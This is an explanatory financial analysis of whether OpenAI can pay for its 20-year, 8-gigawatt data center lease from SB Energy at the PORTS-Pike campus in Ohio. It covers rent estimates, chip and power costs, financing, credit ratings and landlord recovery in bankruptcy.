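# Can OpenAI pay for its 20-year Ohio data center lease?

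## What OpenAI leased in Ohio, and from whom

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, near Piketon in Pike County, southern Ohio, is a planned group of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. Data center companies measure capacity by the electricity the computers use. The landlord is SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will supply the computing systems. It has also promised to cover part of the loss, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI fails to pay for roughly the first half of the site.

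OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 is about $35 billion. The company loses money and has no rating from any of the major credit rating agencies. SB Energy plans to deliver the buildings between 2028 and 2032, so 20-year leases on them would end between 2048 and 2052. It is unclear whether OpenAI will have the money to pay rent until about 2050. This also matters to SB Energy, which has to use the expected rent to raise money for construction, and to Nvidia, which has backed part of the rent with its own credit.

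### The landlord, the tenant and the chip supplier

The Ohio lease consists of 17 leases, one per building, which 17 SB Energy subsidiaries signed with an OpenAI affiliate, according to Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an entry in a trade directory of data centers. The leases are "triple-net", which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent.

SB Energy, the landlord, will run the data center buildings, and OpenAI will run the computers in them. SB Energy provides everything up to the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers, and its customers bring the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), which summarizes the filing SB Energy made to sell shares to the public. This division of work fits both companies' announcements from the same day. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* that SB Energy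 will "build, own, and operate the data center", and Nvidia wrote in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that OpenAI will build and operate an "AI factory" on the site.

The rent covers only what the industry calls land, power and shell, which means the site, its electricity supply and the buildings. The chips inside are a separate expense. NVIDIA expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of its systems at the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, and expects the site to go through several generations in 20 years.

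SB Energy has never run a data center. It started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a data center construction and operations firm. As of June 2026, it was operating about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas, according to the share filing (Latitude Media, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $138.7 million. Its contracted backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts for work not yet performed, was $439 billion, nearly all of it data center rent. OpenAI's Ohio leases account for 8.0 of the 8.8 gigawatts of data center capacity that SB Energy has under contract, so SB Energy's future depends heavily on OpenAI.

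OpenAI also owns part of its landlord. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were investing a combined $1 billion in SB Energy, and it signed a first, smaller lease at the same time. OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price, valued at $5.5 billion (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*). SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, a trivial sum beside the rent. The warrants are more significant because OpenAI gains if investors value SB Energy highly, and that valuation would depend mostly on OpenAI's own promise to pay.

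Nvidia is the campus's exclusive supplier of computing systems, an investor in SB Energy, and a guarantor, which is a company that promises to pay some or all of a loss if another company fails to pay. The August announcement put its investment in SB Energy at $1.5 billion, and the later share filing shows a second $1.5 billion. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the amended filing, explains that Nvidia paid the first sum in advance for shares at 90 percent of whatever price SB Energy gets when it goes public. Nvidia will use the second sum to buy shares at the full price, under an agreement that lapses if the purchase has not closed by 15 May 2027. SB Energy filed for its public offering on 1 September, but by October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December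 or Later for an IPO*.

### The site and its power

The campus is named after the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the US government enriched uranium for its defense programs during the Cold War. The Department of Energy still controls that land and is cleaning it up. The Department of Energy (2026) described leasing part of it to an SB Energy affiliate in a March fact sheet. Baxtel gives the leased area as 189 acres, for one data center building. Most of the campus is on private land. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal permitting council, describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site.

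Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026. Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations. Two buildings on about 1,300 acres of the private land still need a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which asked for more time in September. Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), the government's public tracker, now lists 29 January 2027 as the completion date for the federal reviews. The county has not settled its terms either. Pike County (2026) published a draft for public comment on 18 November that provides for "up to seventeen" buildings and ties most of SB Energy's payments to the number built.

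Electricity is the larger uncertainty. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on the existing equipment of AEP, the regional utility. The remaining 90% or so of the campus needs new transmission lines and new gas-fired power plants. A SoftBank affiliate is developing the plants, and SB Energy does not expect to own or operate them. Under the current plan, their owner would be a company held jointly by the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender. The company would use $33.3 billion of Japanese money provided for in a trade agreement between the two countries.

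SB Energy's own documents differ on how firm that money is. In the permitting notice, the company wrote that the Commerce Department had already awarded the funding. In the November version of its share filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, it stated that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between itself and any government body on the plants. Both could be true, since the SoftBank affiliate might be the one to sign. But the share filing is the better guide, because a company is legally liable for misleading statements in one. Ohio's siting board will not hold its first hearing on the first gas plant, a 1.77-gigawatt unit, until 10 December.

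All this bears on the rent, because OpenAI pays nothing for a building that SB Energy has not finished.

### What the gigawatt figures measure

One gigawatt is a billion watts. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters) estimates that this is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes on average. A data center needs power for cooling and other site uses as well as for its computers, so its total power is larger than the power its computers receive. An IT-gigawatt (IT-GW) is one billion watts delivered to the computing equipment. OpenAI's leases measure capacity in IT-gigawatts, but announcements about power plants don't.

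| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | New generation that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build, at least 9.2 GW of it gas-fired |
| 8 IT-GW | Capacity that OpenAI has leased, in 17 buildings (8,024 megawatts in the share filing) |
| 4.25 IT-GW | The portion that Nvidia's guarantee supports, in the first nine buildings |
| 3.75 IT-GW | The remainder, which Nvidia has an option to support later |
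| 800 megawatts | The first capacity, which OpenAI expects in 2028 |

In the joint press release, which links the top two rows, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that at least 10 GW of new generation "results in" 8 IT-GW of capacity for AI. Cooling and other site uses account for some of the gap, and SB Energy has promised to offer any surplus to the public grid. The Department of Energy had called the project a 10 GW data center in March, five months before OpenAI signed, and that label is still in use. Kirkland & Ellis, the landlord's law firm, uses both numbers in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), which describes SB Energy as building a "10 GW data center" and OpenAI as the customer for 8 IT-GW. Multiplying a rent per IT-gigawatt by 10 instead of 8 would overstate what OpenAI owes by 25%.

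OpenAI's earlier lease from SB Energy shows a similar gap. The company announced it in January as 1.2 GW, but the lease seems to cover the campus in Milam County, Texas, that SB Energy now lists at 753 MW of IT capacity.

SB Energy reports about 800 megawatts of data center capacity under construction, which is the total for Milam County and a 50-megawatt project called Cosmos. This capacity is separate from the 800-megawatt first phase in Ohio. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, a profile for investors in new share offerings, quotes the company's description of the whole 8.0 IT-GW in Ohio as "contracted but not yet under construction".

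Some early coverage also got the length of the lease wrong. SentiSense's market-news summary *Nvidia Pledges Over $100B to Back OpenAI's Massive Ohio AI Data Center* gave it as 20 years in one paragraph and ten in the next. OpenAI, Nvidia and the landlord's lawyers all said it was 20 years, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, mentioned "20-year leases to OpenAI" in remarks that Jon Peddie Research reported with Nvidia's quarterly results.

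### How a promise of rent differs from a loan

OpenAI has received no cash from SB Energy under these leases and owes no rent on them yet, whereas a borrower gets cash on the first day and owes it back whatever happens to what the money bought. According to its announcement, OpenAI "will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available for lease", which means building by building from 2028. If the gas plants are two years late, most of the rent will be delayed too. The tenant can terminate the leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and SB Energy can terminate them if the credit support it requires does not arrive by its deadlines.

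It is therefore a mistake either to count all 20 years of rent as OpenAI's debt or to ignore the total. Once a building opens, the tenant owes rent whether or not the computers inside earn anything, so the lease becomes much like a loan. A lease that has not begun does not yet appear as a liability on the tenant's balance sheet, so the accounts are a poor guide until then. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the rating agency Moody's had counted some $662 billion of such future data center leases at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet, which have large established businesses to pay from.

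SB Energy will do the borrowing for the Ohio project. The company estimates that its data centers will require about $173 billion in capital spending over roughly six years, most of it presumably in Ohio. People familiar with the plans told Rooprai and Bautzer in August that the financing would start with equity, possibly from the public offering and from SoftBank directly. Debt would follow, probably including project finance loans and perhaps bonds.

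Project finance is lending that a borrower repays mainly from one project's income. Here that income is OpenAI's rent, so a bank that lends against a building in Pike County is relying on OpenAI to pay it. Lenders usually start with a credit rating, an agency's published opinion of how likely a company is to pay what it owes. An investment-grade rating means the agency considers default unlikely, so lenders charge less interest. OpenAI has no such rating. Nvidia, explaining why it stepped in, wrote that AI labs like OpenAI may have strong demand and fast-growing revenue and still lack "investment-grade financing capacity". OpenAI plans to pay the rent from the revenue and cash flow it expects from growth, and from capital raised from investors.

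## How much rent OpenAI will owe, and when

OpenAI will probably owe about $2 billion a year for the first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus, and close to $20 billion a year once all 17 buildings are open. Both figures are estimates based on the contracted backlog in SB Energy's share filing, averaged over 20 years, so the early bills may well be smaller. The computers to fill the buildings would cost several times as much as the rent. OpenAI owes nothing until SB Energy finishes a building, and in early December 2026 SB Energy still lacked some of the permits, most of the power and most of the money it needs.

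### From the backlog to a yearly rent

The quickest way to estimate the rent is to divide SB Energy's whole backlog, $439 billion, by the 8.8 IT-GW it has under contract. That gives about $50 billion per IT-GW, or $2.5 billion a year if every lease runs for 20 years. At that rate, OpenAI's annual rent would be $2 billion for the first 800 megawatts, $10.6 billion for the 4.25 IT-GW that Nvidia has backed, and $20 billion for the full 8 IT-GW.

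Some of the $439 billion is unrelated to Ohio. Latitude Media and Axios (2026) both report, from the filing, that $430 billion is for data centers. The other $9 billion or so is presumably for solar and battery power that SB Energy has contracted to sell. The $430 billion covers three campuses, and OpenAI is the tenant at only two of them. A SoftBank affiliate has leased the third, Cosmos in Austin, Texas, for 15 years. SB Energy expects about $2.5 billion in rent from Cosmos, according to a passage of the filing quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026).

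Without Cosmos, $427.5 billion remains for OpenAI's leases in Milam County (753 megawatts) and Ohio (8,024 megawatts). That is $48.7 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or a little over $2.4 billion per gigawatt each year.

| Capacity open | Yearly rent, whole backlog | Yearly rent, OpenAI's leases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 IT-GW | $2.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 4.25 IT-GW | $10.6 billion | $10.3 billion |
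| 8 IT-GW | $20.0 billion | $19.5 billion |

The correction is small. By the second method, the Ohio leases are worth about $390 billion over their term, and the average building, at 472 megawatts, rents for about $1.15 billion a year.

The second method still assumes that OpenAI pays the same rate in Texas as in Ohio, for the same 20 years. This assumption has little effect on the estimate, because the Texas site, in Milam County, accounts for under a tenth of the capacity. Two other leases suggest a range for the Texas rate. The SoftBank affiliate's rent at Cosmos works out at $3.3 billion per IT-GW a year. Hut 8, another data center developer, signed a cheaper lease in May 2026 with a tenant that has a high investment-grade rating. *Hut 8 Commercializes First Phase of 1 GW Beacon Point* (Joshi, 2026) gives its terms as 352 megawatts for 15 years at $9.8 billion, or about $1.9 billion per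 IT-GW a year. OpenAI's Ohio rent would be $18.9 billion a year if it paid the Cosmos rate in Texas, and $20.0 billion if it paid the Hut 8 rate there.

Compared with the same two leases, $2.4 billion seems a believable price. OpenAI would pay about 30% more than Hut 8's tenant, roughly what one would expect for a tenant without a credit rating, and less than the SoftBank affiliate pays for a far smaller building.

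Construction costs offer another check on the rent. SB Energy's $173 billion budget for data centers works out at $19.6 billion per IT-GW. The average rent would return about 12% of the building cost each year and repay it in about eight years, before interest and running costs. Blackstone, the investment firm, is aiming for an initial return of 5.75% to 7% at a new trust that will buy finished data centers with investment-grade tenants, according to Sightline Climate, which covers data center deals. The two returns aren't strictly comparable, because Blackstone would be buying existing buildings and SB Energy has yet to build any data centers. But it makes sense for SB Energy's return to be higher, because it is taking on both the construction risk and OpenAI's credit risk.

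### What could make the estimate wrong

The backlog is management's estimate, not an audited total of invoices. Quartr notes that it depends on SB Energy delivering the projects and on the company's assumptions. If those assumptions include inflation adjustments in later years, for example, the early rent would be below the average.

A bigger error could come from renewal options, which let a tenant stay on after the first term. Hut 8's lease, for example, is worth $9.8 billion for the first 15 years and up to $25.1 billion if the tenant takes up every option. If SB Energy had counted renewals in its backlog, spreading the total over 20 years would greatly overstate the rent. This seems unlikely, because the company's figure for Cosmos covers only the initial term, and counting years that no tenant has agreed to would be a loose use of "contracted".

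The backlog may also include money other than rent. Renaissance Capital quotes SB Energy as saying that its data center income comes from leases and "service level agreements", which set standards for how reliably the landlord runs the building. OpenAI would owe any fees under these agreements to SB Energy as well, so including them does little to distort an estimate of OpenAI's total bill.

SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants with the Texas lease. It accounts for them as a discount to the tenant and will subtract their cost from its lease revenue over the term, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January, less than 1% of the data center backlog.

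Of these problems, only renewals seem likely to move the full yearly rent far from $20 billion. The timing of the payments is less certain than their average size.

### When the payments would start and how they would grow

Data center rents usually rise every year. Blackstone's new trust wants leases of 10 to 20 years with increases of 2% to 3% a year, which Sightline Climate treats as close to an industry standard. If OpenAI's rent rises 2.5% a year, the first year's rent on each building would be 22% below the 20-year average and the last year's 25% above it. The rent on an average Ohio building would then rise from about $900 million in the first year to $1.44 billion in the twentieth.

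The table below assumes that the first 800 megawatts open in 2028 and that SB Energy adds 1.8 IT-GW a year from 2029 through 2032. The real schedule will be less even, but this roughly approximates it.

| End of year | Capacity open | Yearly rent if flat | Yearly rent if it rises 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.8 IT-GW | $1.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2029 | 2.6 IT-GW | $6.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
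| 2030 | 4.4 IT-GW | $10.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 2031 | 6.2 IT-GW | $15.1 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 2032 | 8.0 IT-GW | $19.5 billion | $15.9 billion |

These are the yearly rates OpenAI would reach by each December. It would pay less than that during the year, since a building that opens in October adds only three months of rent. With yearly increases, the annual rent would keep rising after 2032 and pass $20 billion in the early 2040s.

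For about the next three years, the Ohio rent is small relative to OpenAI's revenue, which the company expects to be about $35 billion in 2026. If SB Energy keeps to its schedule, the rent would become a large expense around 2030, at roughly $9 billion to $11 billion a year.

### The chips would cost several times the rent

The rent doesn't cover the computers inside the buildings. According to DataCenterNews US, Nvidia's estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion per generation for the first 4.25 IT-GW covers about 1.5 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including the servers and networking around it.

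Scaling from 4.25 to 8 IT-GW gives $282 billion to $376 billion for one generation. Nvidia had some reason to choose generous numbers, because it is the seller and published them while explaining to its shareholders why the deal was worth backing. But it also put OpenAI's existing and possible purchases at about 16 gigawatts and $600 billion through 2030. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion for a campus of this size, which is within the range above.

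The yearly cost of the chips depends on how long they stay useful. Assuming a five-year life, one generation for the whole campus costs $56 billion to $75 billion a year, or three to four times the rent. If OpenAI kept the chips for seven years, the cost would fall to $40 billion to $54 billion a year, still at least twice the rent. If it replaced them after four years, the cost would rise to $71 billion to $94 billion a year. Over the 20 years of the leases, four generations at today's prices would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, compared with about $390 billion in rent.

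The chip costs also come earlier, because OpenAI pays rent on a building over 20 years but has to fill it with chips at the start. On the schedule above, the 1.8 IT-GW that open in 2029 would need $64 billion to $85 billion of Nvidia systems, while the campus's rent that year would be about $6 billion. OpenAI could spread out the payments by renting the systems or finding an investor to own them, but that would add a financing charge. Either way, if OpenAI runs short of money in the early years, the systems are a more likely cause than the rent.

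Besides rent, OpenAI has promised to cover the project's energy and infrastructure costs. Computers drawing 8 gigawatts around the clock use about 70 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $700 million to the annual bill. At an assumed price of 5 cents, electricity would cost about $3.5 billion a year, not counting power for cooling.

Rent, chips and electricity for the full campus would together cost roughly $80 billion to $98 billion a year, if the chips last five years. Rent would be about a fifth to a quarter of that.

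The gap between rent and total cost also explains why headline figures for the project vary so much. Ohio's share of SB Energy's construction budget, in proportion to its capacity, is about $157 billion. The gas plants add an estimated $33 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026), and the first generation of chips adds $282 billion to $376 billion. The total is between about $470 billion and $570 billion. A headline figure of $500 billion or more for the campus therefore has to include the first generation of chips. It also combines spending by several parties, so it does not measure what OpenAI owes.

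### What has to happen before rent is due

A building counts as finished when the landlord has satisfied the "applicable ready-for-service conditions under the lease", according to an Nvidia securities filing quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Nvidia expects this to happen from 2028. The conditions presumably require working power and cooling. The leases also set milestones for connecting water, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy plans to cool the buildings mostly with air and closed loops of water. The loops need a large amount of water at the start and less after that.

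The first 800 megawatts need fairly little to reach this point. They equal the capacity of fewer than two average buildings, and AEP can supply most of the power with its existing equipment. A 2028 opening looks possible, even though SB Energy had laid no foundations by early November.

#### Power for the other 90%

The gas plants, the pipeline to feed them and the new transmission lines were at very different stages in November 2026. Portsmouth Gas DevCo is the applicant for the plants. Its 1.77-gigawatt plant is the furthest along. The staff of Ohio's siting board had until 5 December to report on it, and the board will hold a hearing on 6 January, after the one in December. A second plant, of 5 gigawatts, was still at the pre-application stage on 16 November. A third, of about 3.5 gigawatts, appears only in a filing with PJM, the regional grid operator. The pipeline had no application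 on file as of 12 November.

At the planned ratio of 10 gigawatts of generation to 8 IT-GW of computing, a 1.77-gigawatt plant would support about 1.4 IT-GW. Together with the first 800 megawatts, that makes 2.2 IT-GW, for which OpenAI would owe roughly $5.4 billion a year in rent. The remaining $14 billion a year depends on plants for which no one had submitted a full application by mid-November.

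The grid is unlikely to fill the gap because PJM's market is already so short of capacity that Latitude Media doubted it could supply the full load. Transmission is in better shape than the power plants. AEP filed a settlement for a 765-kilovolt line on 3 November, but one of the settlement's conditions is a study by PJM.

It is also unclear whether the plants will get their turbines in time. On 10 November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge for withdrawing from reservations of power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy amended its share filing but still said it had "access to turbine reservations that meet our project timelines". SoftBank may have given up equipment that was meant for other sites or that exceeded its needs. The amendment also removed the word "contracted" from a statement that the gas plants were not yet "financed, constructed or contracted", which suggests that someone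 has signed a contract for at least part of the work. The funding is still uncertain, since SB Energy describes the Japanese commitments as "subject to political and budgetary processes".

#### Money for construction

SB Energy can't pay for the buildings with its own cash. At the end of September it had $997 million of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt, $1.2 billion of it due within a year. At SB Energy's average cost, one Ohio building would take about $9 billion.

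The public offering was supposed to supply some of the equity. Latitude Media reported a target of $5 billion to $7 billion, which is less than the cost of one building but could serve as the equity supporting loans for several. SB Energy first aimed to list its shares in September, but investor interest then weakened. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, wrote on 22 September that the main AI investments were holding up but that smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), a Chinese account of the October report in The Information, links SB Energy's possible delay to fast-cooling interest in data center offerings. Investors were demanding a higher return to lend to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the yields on some of its bonds had jumped. Firmus, an Australian competitor,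 had withdrawn its own offering.

SB Energy amended its filing on 19 November, so it hasn't given up on the listing. The delay need not stop construction, because SoftBank could put in the equity itself. But SB Energy already relies on a parent company. It expects to stay in business over the coming year partly because that company has guaranteed the completion of another project, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

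Loans would have to cover most of the cost, and they would be far larger than any SB Energy has arranged. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, described a bond issue in May as SB Energy's largest project financing up to that point. The bonds paid for Cosmos, which has 50 megawatts of IT capacity. The 17 Ohio buildings average more than nine times that capacity each.

#### The county's terms

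The most detailed public evidence of how SB Energy will stage the work comes from Pike County. On 18 November the county commissioners approved a term sheet, a non-binding summary of the main terms for a later contract. The county's outside lawyer told the meeting that no money would arrive until the two parties sign a final agreement (Salley 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The commissioners had received the full document only that day. At a second meeting on 24 November, residents spent more than three hours questioning the terms and talking about their land, health and homes (Salley 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*).

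Under the draft, which names OpenAI as the tenant, Pike County would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years and collect these payments in its place:

| Payment | Amount | When SB Energy would owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Early payments in place of property tax | $120 million in total | From signing to September 2029, whether or not any building is operating |
| Yearly payments in place of property tax | $5.4 million per building | For 15 years, only for operating buildings |
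| Upfront capital | $300 million in total | $100 million each when construction financing closes for buildings 1, 3 and 5 |
| Share of local sales tax | $5.9 million to $8.8 million per building a year | For 15 years, for operating buildings; conditions still under discussion |

The two yearly payments are large for the county, but together they come to between $11 million and $14 million per building, about 1% of an average building's rent. Even if SB Energy passed all of it on to OpenAI, as a triple-net lease might allow, OpenAI's ability to pay would hardly change.

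Sales tax on the computers matters much more. Each percentage point would add $2.8 billion to $3.8 billion to the cost of one generation of chips for the full campus. SB Energy is discussing terms with the state of Ohio, which can exempt data centers from the tax.

The term sheet also allows for a smaller campus, since the yearly payments depend on the number of buildings. The payments for buildings 1, 3 and 5 suggest that SB Energy expects to raise construction money in stages instead of all at once. OpenAI's 17 separate leases are consistent with that. If SB Energy built only nine buildings, OpenAI would owe about $10.3 billion a year and nothing for the other eight.

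### What a delay would do to OpenAI

If everything after the first 800 megawatts opened a year late, OpenAI would have paid about $17.5 billion less rent by any given date in the mid-2030s. It would still owe most of that money eventually, because a 20-year lease that starts a year late also ends a year late. If the delay ran past SB Energy's milestones, OpenAI could also use its right to end the leases as leverage to negotiate a lower rent. That leverage would be greatest if computing space had become cheaper in the meantime.

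But OpenAI is renting the campus in order to earn money from it, and a late building earns nothing. Using the same average building as before, the yearly costs are:

- $1.15 billion of rent
- $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion for chips, if they last five years
- about $200 million for electricity, at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour

The total is $4.7 billion to $5.8 billion. If OpenAI could earn more than that from the building's computers, as its growth plans imply, each year of delay would cost it more than it saves and reduce its ability to pay. If it would earn less, the delay would spare it a loss, so someone who doubts those plans could reasonably see the slow progress in Ohio as protection.

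The skeptic's view is weak on the timing of payments, because OpenAI saves money on a late building only if it has not yet paid for the computers. An average building holds $17 billion to $22 billion of Nvidia systems. If a gas plant were delayed by a year while these systems sat in a warehouse, they would lose $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion in value, about three to four times the rent that OpenAI avoided. OpenAI could reduce the loss by installing them at another site with spare power.

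OpenAI could also run into trouble if the first buildings open roughly on time but the gas plants fall behind. It would then be paying about $2 billion a year for a tenth of the capacity it had planned on, and would have to buy the rest of its computing power elsewhere at the market price at the time.

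## Why the landlord's lenders wanted another company's credit

An average Ohio building will cost SB Energy about $9 billion, and OpenAI owes no rent on it until SB Energy finishes it. SB Energy therefore has to borrow against rent that is years away. The financing structure was still undecided in August, so any loan terms are guesswork. If SB Energy borrowed 80% of the cost of one building, or $7.4 billion, at 8% interest, it would owe about $750 million a year for 20 years. OpenAI's average rent of $1.15 billion a year would cover that one and a half times, but lenders would be relying on that rent because the building would earn nothing without a tenant.

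The tenant's credit also affects the interest rate on the loan. At 6% interest, SB Energy would owe about $645 million a year on the same building. Across 17 buildings, the difference of two percentage points comes to about $1.8 billion a year, almost a tenth of the rent.

Milbank says the May bond issue for Cosmos raised $999 million and describes the bonds as "high yield", meaning below investment grade. Ohio's share of the construction budget is more than 150 times what the bonds raised.

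In the essay that accompanied the guarantee, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that many of the labs developing the most advanced AI "are growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". He argued that a lack of computing power holds these labs back, and that more of it would bring in more revenue. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang has an obvious reason to describe the problem as a shortage of credit rather than a shortage of profit. The difference hardly matters to a lender, because either way the tenant can't yet show the steady cash flow that normally supports a 20-year loan.

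OpenAI had been relying on other companies' credit well before the Ohio deal. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive on the strategy: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" At the time, OpenAI had little debt of its own, while its suppliers and their lenders carried the loans.

### OpenAI's missing credit rating

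Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reported on 8 September that bankers for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were trying to get the two companies investment-grade credit ratings before they sell shares to the public. They are aiming for BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating on S&P's scale, according to 鲍's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. With that rating, the labs could borrow from insurers, banks and other cautious investors, many of which can't buy lower-rated bonds.

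The case for a rating rests mostly on the labs' valuations. Private investors value them at close to $1 trillion, so a lab that ran short of cash could in principle sell shares to pay its debts. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was also losing money when all three major agencies gave it investment-grade ratings in 2026. But GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* reports that SpaceX had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities, and points out that a company repays debt out of free cash flow, not its share price. A high valuation is also least dependable when a company most needs to raise money, since investors would probably lower OpenAI's valuation at the first sign that it might miss a payment.

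S&P has already judged OpenAI's promises indirectly, through its rating of Oracle, the software company that builds data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. In the summer of 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- and called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Oracle's $168 billion of debt and negative free cash flow also contributed to the cut. Still, Oracle made more than $20 billion of operating profit in its latest financial year. It would be odd for S&P to give OpenAI, which loses money, the same rating as a profitable company it downgraded partly for depending on OpenAI.

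Even a BBB- rating might not satisfy the Ohio lenders. 鲍 notes that after SpaceX issued its bonds, investors demanded a higher return than its ratings implied. Agencies also revise their ratings, and the last Ohio lease would run until about 2052. Any downgrade from BBB- during that time would take OpenAI below investment grade.

### What a landlord recovers from a bankrupt tenant

A tenant in bankruptcy can keep a lease or reject it. If OpenAI went bankrupt and kept a building, it would have to pay the rent it had missed and continue paying in full, so SB Energy would lose little. OpenAI would presumably keep the buildings that earned more than they cost. Each building has a separate lease, so OpenAI might be able to keep the best few and reject the rest, unless the contracts tie the leases together.

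When a bankrupt tenant rejects a lease, the landlord can claim damages for the rent it will no longer receive. Section 502(b)(6) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code caps that claim so that one landlord with a long lease can't crowd out the other creditors. As the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of California quotes the statute, the cap is the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term (up to three years), whichever is greater. The landlord can also claim any rent that was already overdue.

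American Inns of Court's *It’s the Leased You Can Do*, a guide for lawyers, uses the example of a lease at $5,000 a month. With five years left, 15% of the remaining rent is $45,000, which is less than one year's rent, so the landlord can claim the full year's $60,000. With ten years left, 15% is $90,000, so the landlord can claim that instead.

Courts disagree about what the 15% measures. Under the "time approach", as the law firm Pillsbury explains it, the landlord can claim the rent due during the next 15% of the remaining term. Under the "rent approach", it can claim 15% of all the rent still to come, up to the next three years' rent. The two approaches give the same amount if the rent is flat. If the rent rises over the term, the rent approach favors the landlord because it counts the later years, when the rent is higher.

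The statute's wording seems to favor the time approach. Bayard (2016), another law firm, describes a ruling in which Judge Carey reasoned that because one year is a length of time, the 15% compared with it must be one too. Carey also thought that a share of the total rent would make the words "without acceleration" meaningless in a lease with rising rent. Courts in Illinois, Michigan and New York had earlier chosen the rent approach because they thought it was closer to what Congress intended. But the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York (2023) chose the time approach when it revisited the question in the case of Century 21, a department store chain.

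Suppose OpenAI rejected the lease on an average Ohio building two years after the building opened, with 18 years left. Under the time approach, 15 percent of those 18 years is 2.7 years, so neither the one-year minimum nor the three-year maximum applies.

| One average building, 18 years left | Flat rent | Rent rising 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent still to come | $20.7 billion | $21.2 billion |
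| Most SB Energy could claim, time approach | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Most SB Energy could claim, rent approach | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |

In the last cell, the three-year limit reduces the claim, which would be $3.2 billion at 15% of the remaining rent. The legal dispute is therefore worth at most about $300 million per building. The cap matters far more, since it removes at least 85% of the future rent from SB Energy's claim.

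SB Energy might not collect even the capped amount. It would have to show that it had lost that much, and it would have little to claim if a new tenant soon took the building at a similar rent. Its claim would also normally rank alongside those of OpenAI's other unsecured creditors. If unsecured creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar, for example, SB Energy would get about $1.2 billion on a flat-rent lease, enough to make about 20 months of payments on the example loan. It would still owe its lenders roughly $7.1 billion.

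The total could be a little higher. According to the National Law Review, courts have counted property tax, insurance and maintenance as rent when calculating the cap, which helps a landlord with triple-net leases. Courts disagree about whether the cap applies to certain other claims, which could matter for OpenAI's separate promise to cover energy and infrastructure costs.

All of this assumes that SB Energy has a claim against OpenAI itself. An OpenAI affiliate signed the Ohio leases, and SB Energy describes OpenAI as a customer "through" affiliates, in a passage quoted by Renaissance Capital. If the affiliate has few assets and the parent has not guaranteed the rent, OpenAI could let the affiliate fail and keep its other property out of SB Energy's reach. Cape Fear Advisors, Latitude Media and Quartr do not report a parent guarantee in their accounts of the share filing, although the leases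 may contain one.

At a data center campus in Michigan, an Oracle subsidiary is the tenant and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. The rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the landlord's $14 billion of notes BBB, which is investment grade. A guarantee from OpenAI's parent would be worth less to lenders than Oracle's, because the parent has no credit rating either.

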